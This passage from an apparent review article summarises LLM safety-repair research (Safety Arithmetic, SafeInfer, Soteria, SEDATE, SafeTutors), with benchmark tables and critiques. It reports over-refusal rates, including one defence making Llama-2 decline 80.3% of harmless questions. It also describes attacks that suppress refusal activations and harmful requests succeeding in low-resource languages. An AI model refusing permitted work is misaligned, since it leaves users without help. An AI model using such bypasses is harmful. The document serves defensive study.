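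On AdvBench, Safety Arithmetic also did a little better than two existing methods that change how a model chooses its words, SafeDecoding (8.2%) and Self-CD (9.6%). It was much less effective against an attacker who could change the model itself. An attack that suppresses the activations associated with refusing raised the repaired model's rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 8.2% to 19.5%. The unrepaired model's rate under the same attack was 26.4%, so the repair still helped but had lost most of its effect.

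Even without an attack, the repaired EvolCodeAlpaca still gave harmful answers to about half of the AdvBench instructions, and the repaired Mistral-7B to about a quarter.

### Costs of the repair

Safety Arithmetic requires training a harmful copy of a model for each model family, although Hazra and colleagues call the method "training-free". That copy is dangerous because it readily answers harmful questions. The researchers kept the harmful answers in NicheHazardQA private for safety reasons, so another team would also have to find or write its own.

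The method requires access to a model's parameters and activations, so anyone can use it on an open model such as Llama 2, but only the developer can use it on a closed one such as ChatGPT. Once in place, it adds little computing time, because adding a vector is a small part of the model's calculations.

The method also requires choosing at least three settings: the share of parameters to keep, λ and α. Keeping more than about 10% of the harm direction lowered the MMLU score considerably. The researchers wrote that they had chosen λ and α by experiment but hadn't searched for the best settings, so it's unclear how much tuning a new model would need. They tested only models with up to about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might need different values.

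## Later safety research: decoding, languages and tutoring

Hazra's group released another repair method, SafeInfer, in 2024 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. Like Safety Arithmetic, it uses examples of safe answers and a copy of the model trained to be harmful. However, it works only while the model is writing an answer, and never changes the parameters of the model it protects.

### Correcting each word

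Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, describe two steps. The first adds a safety vector to the activations. To make it, the researchers prepared about 100 prompts, each with ten harmful questions and safe answers to them, followed by one more question. They ran these through the model and recorded the output of certain attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They chose the heads that matter most when a model picks up a task from examples. They averaged each head's output over the prompts, summed the averages to get the vector SV, and added half of it to the activations h in the ninth layer:

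h′ = h + 0.5 × SV

The second step corrects the choice of each next word. The steered model gives every possible next word x a probability P(x), and the harmful copy gives it a probability H(x). The method takes the larger of the two for each word and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which gives C(x). It then scores each word:

score(x) = P(x) − 0.99 × C(x)

In an invented example, the steered model is about to answer a harmful question and gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5, "Sorry" 0.4 and "Well" 0.1. The harmful copy gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The larger values for each word are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The final scores are about −0.14 for "Sure", 0.12 for "Sorry" and 0.03 for "Well", so "Sorry" moves into first place. When the two models agree, every score shrinks by the same proportion and the order stays the same, so the correction can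 leave harmless answers mostly unchanged. The method requires running a second model for every word, although the researchers reduced the number of extra calls with a standard shortcut.

They also compiled a test set, HarmEval, of about 550 questions in 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, from malware and child abuse to tailored financial advice. They kept only questions that GPT-4 classed as harmful and that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity on Perspective, an automatic tool for rating comments. The toxicity filter probably removed some politely worded but dangerous questions.

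The table shows attack success rates for the chat version of Llama-2-7B with each step alone and with both, and for Mistral-7B with both:

| Test set | Llama-2, before | Vector only | Word correction only | Both steps | Mistral, before | Mistral, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 69.5% | 29.5% |
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 65.0% | 21.5% |
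| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% | 59.1% | 34.6% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 19.9% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 27.0% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% |
| HarmEval | 21.6% | 14.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 35.1% | 29.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the word correction. The vector alone made Llama-2 slightly worse on TechHazardQA, a set of harmful questions about technology, and raised Mistral's rate on HarmEval from 35.1% to 46.4%.

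The 1.1% on HarmEval, which Banerjee and Mukherjee give as SafeInfer's main result, is probably the least informative figure in the table. The researchers took both the safe examples and the training questions for the harmful copy from HarmEval, and they don't mention setting any questions aside for the test. The results on the other sets are better evidence, and for Llama-2 they are nearly as good. Between a fifth and a half of Mistral's answers were still harmful.

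SafeInfer slightly raised over-refusal in Llama-2, which declined 20.1% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 17.8%. Mistral's rate stayed at 5.2%. SafeDecoding, an existing method, raised Llama-2's rate to 80.3% and was less safe than SafeInfer on most of the test sets. The comparison with Safety Arithmetic is closer, because that method cut Llama-2's over-refusal to 8.7% but left it with a higher attack success rate on AdvBench (6.2%) than SafeInfer did.

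Banerjee and colleagues also tested SafeInfer on a Llama-2 model edited with ROME, and it reduced the model's rate of unsafe responses to zero on four of the six sets. Surprisingly, even before SafeInfer was applied, the edited model was safer than the original on three sets, with its rate on HEx-PHI falling from 49.1% to 24.5%. The group had warned in earlier papers that editing makes models less safe. Part of the difference may be noise, since the unedited model scored 21.6% on HarmEval in one experiment and 12.7% in another.

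### Languages other than English

Developers do most of their safety training in English, and a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Bengali. Translating every question into English first is a common remedy, but it can distort the meaning. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) instead changed a small part of the model for each language. Hazra was again the last author.

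Soteria begins by looking for the attention heads that do the most work in a given language:

1. The researchers translated five simple tasks into the language, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's opposite.
2. They gave the model several examples with correct answers, and recorded each head's average output.
3. They shuffled the answers in the examples, which made the model less likely to answer the next question correctly.
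4. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

Soteria changes the heads with the largest average recovery. The researchers then calculated a harm direction, as in Safety Arithmetic, but subtracted only the differences in those heads' output weights.

Soteria selects heads without using harmful text, although the abstract describes them as those "most responsible for harmful content generation". It picks heads that help with capitals and antonyms in Spanish or Tamil, on the assumption that these are a good place to remove harm. This assumption has some support, because when the researchers instead subtracted the largest 3% of the differences wherever they occurred, about 30–35% of Llama 3.1's answers in widely used languages were harmful, compared with 15–20% with Soteria.

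Soteria modifies about 3% of the model's parameters, but these are spread across half of its roughly 1,000 attention heads, so the change is less selective than it sounds. The percentage is small because each head's output weights are a small part of the model. The repair worked noticeably less well when only a quarter of the heads were modified.

The tests covered twelve languages in three groups, according to how much text is available for training. English, Chinese, Spanish, French and German are high-resource; Hindi, Arabic, Thai and Bulgarian are mid-resource; and Bengali, Tamil and Telugu are low-resource. One test set, MultiJail, has human translations for only five of the twelve, so the researchers used Google Translate for the rest, including Tamil and Telugu. They compiled the other, XThreatBench, themselves. It has 25 questions in each of ten categories, based on Meta's policies,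 and each question appears in all twelve languages, for a total of 3,000.

For these two sets, the researchers give exact figures only for a variant that changes the same heads in every language. Averaging those figures by group gives these attack success rates, before and after the repair:

| Test set and model | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, Llama 3.1 | 42% → 19% | 44% → 25% | 39% → 23% |
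| MultiJail, Qwen 2 | 23% → 11% | 22% → 12% | 30% → 24% |
| MultiJail, Mistral | 30% → 16% | 29% → 23% | 12% → 3% |
| MultiJail, Phi 3.5 | 20% → 4% | 24% → 18% | 22% → 19% |
| XThreatBench, Llama 3.1 | 21% → 13% | 25% → 19% | 20% → 16% |
| XThreatBench, Qwen 2 | 12% → 7% | 15% → 13% | 18% → 16% |
| XThreatBench, Mistral | 20% → 12% | 28% → 20% | 12% → 3% |
| XThreatBench, Phi 3.5 | 10% → 7% | 12% → 15% | 12% → 14% |

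The repair helped most in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, Qwen and Phi improved only slightly on MultiJail, and Phi got worse in five of the twelve languages on XThreatBench. Mistral's very low rates of harmful answers in Tamil and Telugu may partly reflect poor command of those languages, since a garbled answer is unlikely to count as harmful.

Banerjee and colleagues write that low-resource languages had the highest rates on MultiJail before the repair, often above 60%, but none of the exact figures is above 54%. Only Qwen was clearly less safe in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

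It also isn't clear that each language needs its own heads. On a third test set, XSafety, the average rate across all four models and twelve languages was 8.0% before repair, 4.9% with shared heads and 4.3% with separate ones. The shared version is simpler to use and achieves most of the reduction.

General ability hardly changed, as Llama 3.1's MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 72.9%, but the researchers didn't report over-refusal. They tested Soteria against the attack from Hazra's 2025 paper with Sachdeva and Gurevych. That paper had also proposed two defences that have the model reason about a request before answering. On Llama 3.1, Soteria cut the attack's success on MultiJail from 53% to 33% in high-resource languages and from 62% to 36% in low-resource ones.

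### A later comparison

In October 2026, *SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method with both Safety Arithmetic and Soteria. Hazra isn't an author, but Banerjee and Mukherjee are, and one or both of them helped create each of the earlier methods, so the comparison is not fully independent.

SEDATE identifies neurons (small units inside each layer) that are active mainly when a model reads aggressive text. It keeps those that do so in all seven languages studied and monitors them while the model writes. If their activity passes a threshold, it dampens them and pushes the activations towards those of harmless text. If the activity stays high for too long, it replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

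The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TechHazardQA. A separate model gave each answer a cost, which is higher for more harmful answers, and they divided the cost by the answer's length. The table shows the average change across the seven languages compared with the unmodified model, so a negative number means safer:

| Model | Safety Arithmetic | Soteria | Safety instruction in the prompt | SEDATE |
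|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | −0.004 | −0.037 | −0.019 | −0.201 |
| Mistral, base | −0.001 | −0.060 | −0.019 | −0.276 |
| Qwen 2.5, base | −0.021 | +0.011 | −0.053 | −0.140 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | +0.014 | +0.113 | −0.018 | −0.126 |
| Mistral, chat | −0.013 | +0.017 | −0.024 | −0.217 |
| Qwen 2.5, chat | −0.002 | +0.045 | −0.003 | −0.095 |
| Aya, chat | −0.001 | +0.044 | −0.020 | −0.192 |

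SEDATE had the best score in every language on every model. Safety Arithmetic made little difference, and Soteria worsened the chat models' scores in 26 of 28 combinations of model and language. Telling the chat models to be responsible worked better than either of these two methods.

This is hard to reconcile with the Soteria paper, which reported large improvements on the same Llama and Mistral chat models. The scoring may explain part of the conflict. A safe answer has a negative cost, which is divided by the answer's length, so a short refusal scores much better than an equally safe long answer. If Soteria led Llama to write longer safe answers, its score would get worse without any increase in harm. Dividing by length also favours SEDATE, whose last resort is a two-sentence refusal.

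Basu and colleagues also tested SEDATE with Llama Guard, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. In English, the share of unsafe answers fell by 40 percentage points for Mistral's chat model but only by about one point for Llama's. They didn't report this measure for Safety Arithmetic or Soteria, so the ranking of those two is based only on the cost score. They didn't say how strongly they applied either method, and both depend on settings that may need tuning for each model. The comparison is good evidence that the two methods don't automatically work on new models and tests, but weaker evidence that they fail.

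### Safety beyond refusal

By late 2025, Hazra and her collaborators were arguing that refusing harmful requests was too narrow a goal. In their December tutorial at AACL, Hazra, Banerjee and Mukherjee argued that conventional guardrails were no longer enough to handle safety problems. Banerjee and Mukherjee later wrote that fixed filters miss cleverly worded attacks and block harmless questions.

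In 2025, the group produced a set of 15,000 questions for testing whether models cause offence across 11 cultures, and a second set for training them to avoid it. Banerjee and Mukherjee report that this training cut Mistral-7B's rate of culturally harmful answers from 72% to 3%.

The other project was *ProSocialAlign*. Banerjee and colleagues argued that a bare refusal leaves people in distress without help. After removing the harm direction, their method steers answers towards sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgemental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness, and users can choose the weight of each.

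### Tutoring

*SafeTutors*, on which Hazra is first and corresponding author, takes this argument furthest. It examines answers that almost no safety filter would block. Hazra and colleagues argue that the main danger of an AI tutor is that students may learn less, and that toxic text is a smaller problem.

In their example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor suggests putting 2 into the equation to check. An unsafe one replies that x is 5 and shows all the working, which is correct and clear but leaves the student with nothing to do.

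The researchers draw on older studies of tutoring software, which found that students who exploit hints to get answers tend to learn less. But they also cite recent trials in which students with AI tutors learned as much as or more than those in active classes, especially when the tutor guided them step by step. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that a tutor's design matters than the claim that AI tutors generally harm learning.

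The researchers grouped 48 specific risks into 11 dimensions. The cognitive dimension, for example, includes giving a full solution and teaching steps without explaining why they work. Other dimensions cover motivation, false information and whether students check their own work.

They then used language models to turn existing problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry into 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations. Each is meant to elicit a particular failure from the tutor. In one conversation, a student first asks for help with a problem about the price of socks and ends up begging for the answer. The student's messages are generated in advance, so the student keeps asking no matter how good the tutor's hints are.

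All ten open models had failure rates above 60% on at least five dimensions for single questions and at least six in conversations. Larger models didn't reliably do better. In single-question tests across 33 combinations of subject and dimension, the largest Qwen 2.5 model did better than the smallest on 17 and worse on 14. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did much better than the open models on some single-question tests but lost most of that advantage in conversations. In physics, its failure rate on motivation rose from 33% to 98%.

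The most prominent result is that "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% for single questions to 77.8% in conversations. This figure covers only one of the 11 dimensions, the "pedagogical relationship", which is about students trusting the tutor too much, depending on it or becoming emotionally attached to it. Averaged over all dimensions, failures rose much less, by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. Failures involving false information fell from about 61% to 12%.

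Even the large increase may not mean that tutors get worse as a conversation goes on. The judges gave one verdict on each whole conversation of five to eight turns. If a tutor failed on 17.7% of its replies throughout, and one bad reply were enough to fail the conversation, between 62% and 79% of conversations would fail. The judges can't have been that strict on every dimension, because several would then have come close to 100%. But a longer conversation gives a tutor more chances to fail. The two tests also used different questions and different instructions for the judges, so the difference between their results doesn't isolate the effect of length.

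Three language models judged the replies by majority vote. Their instructions were very broad. For a single question, they were to mark a reply as a failure if it showed the risk being tested, but also if it was confusing, gave too much detail or failed to ask a diagnostic question. A reply could therefore count against a dimension without showing the risk the dimension is named after.

In chemistry, the largest Qwen model failed on the cognitive dimension in 66% of its replies, but on a separate, narrower check it gave away the answer or a key step in only 38%. In the same set of checks, the models almost never challenged students to think for themselves, and the best average score was 0.21 out of 5.

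Two doctoral students with teaching experience also judged 900 single replies and 300 conversations. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They present this as a check on the automatic judges, but don't make clear whether the figure compares the students with those judges or only with each other.

No real students used the tutors, so the study can't show how much anyone learned. But it is good evidence that these models tend to provide explanations when a student pushes for them. Whether that is harmful depends partly on the student. Someone revising the night before an exam may need a worked solution, but the benchmark would often count giving one as a failure.
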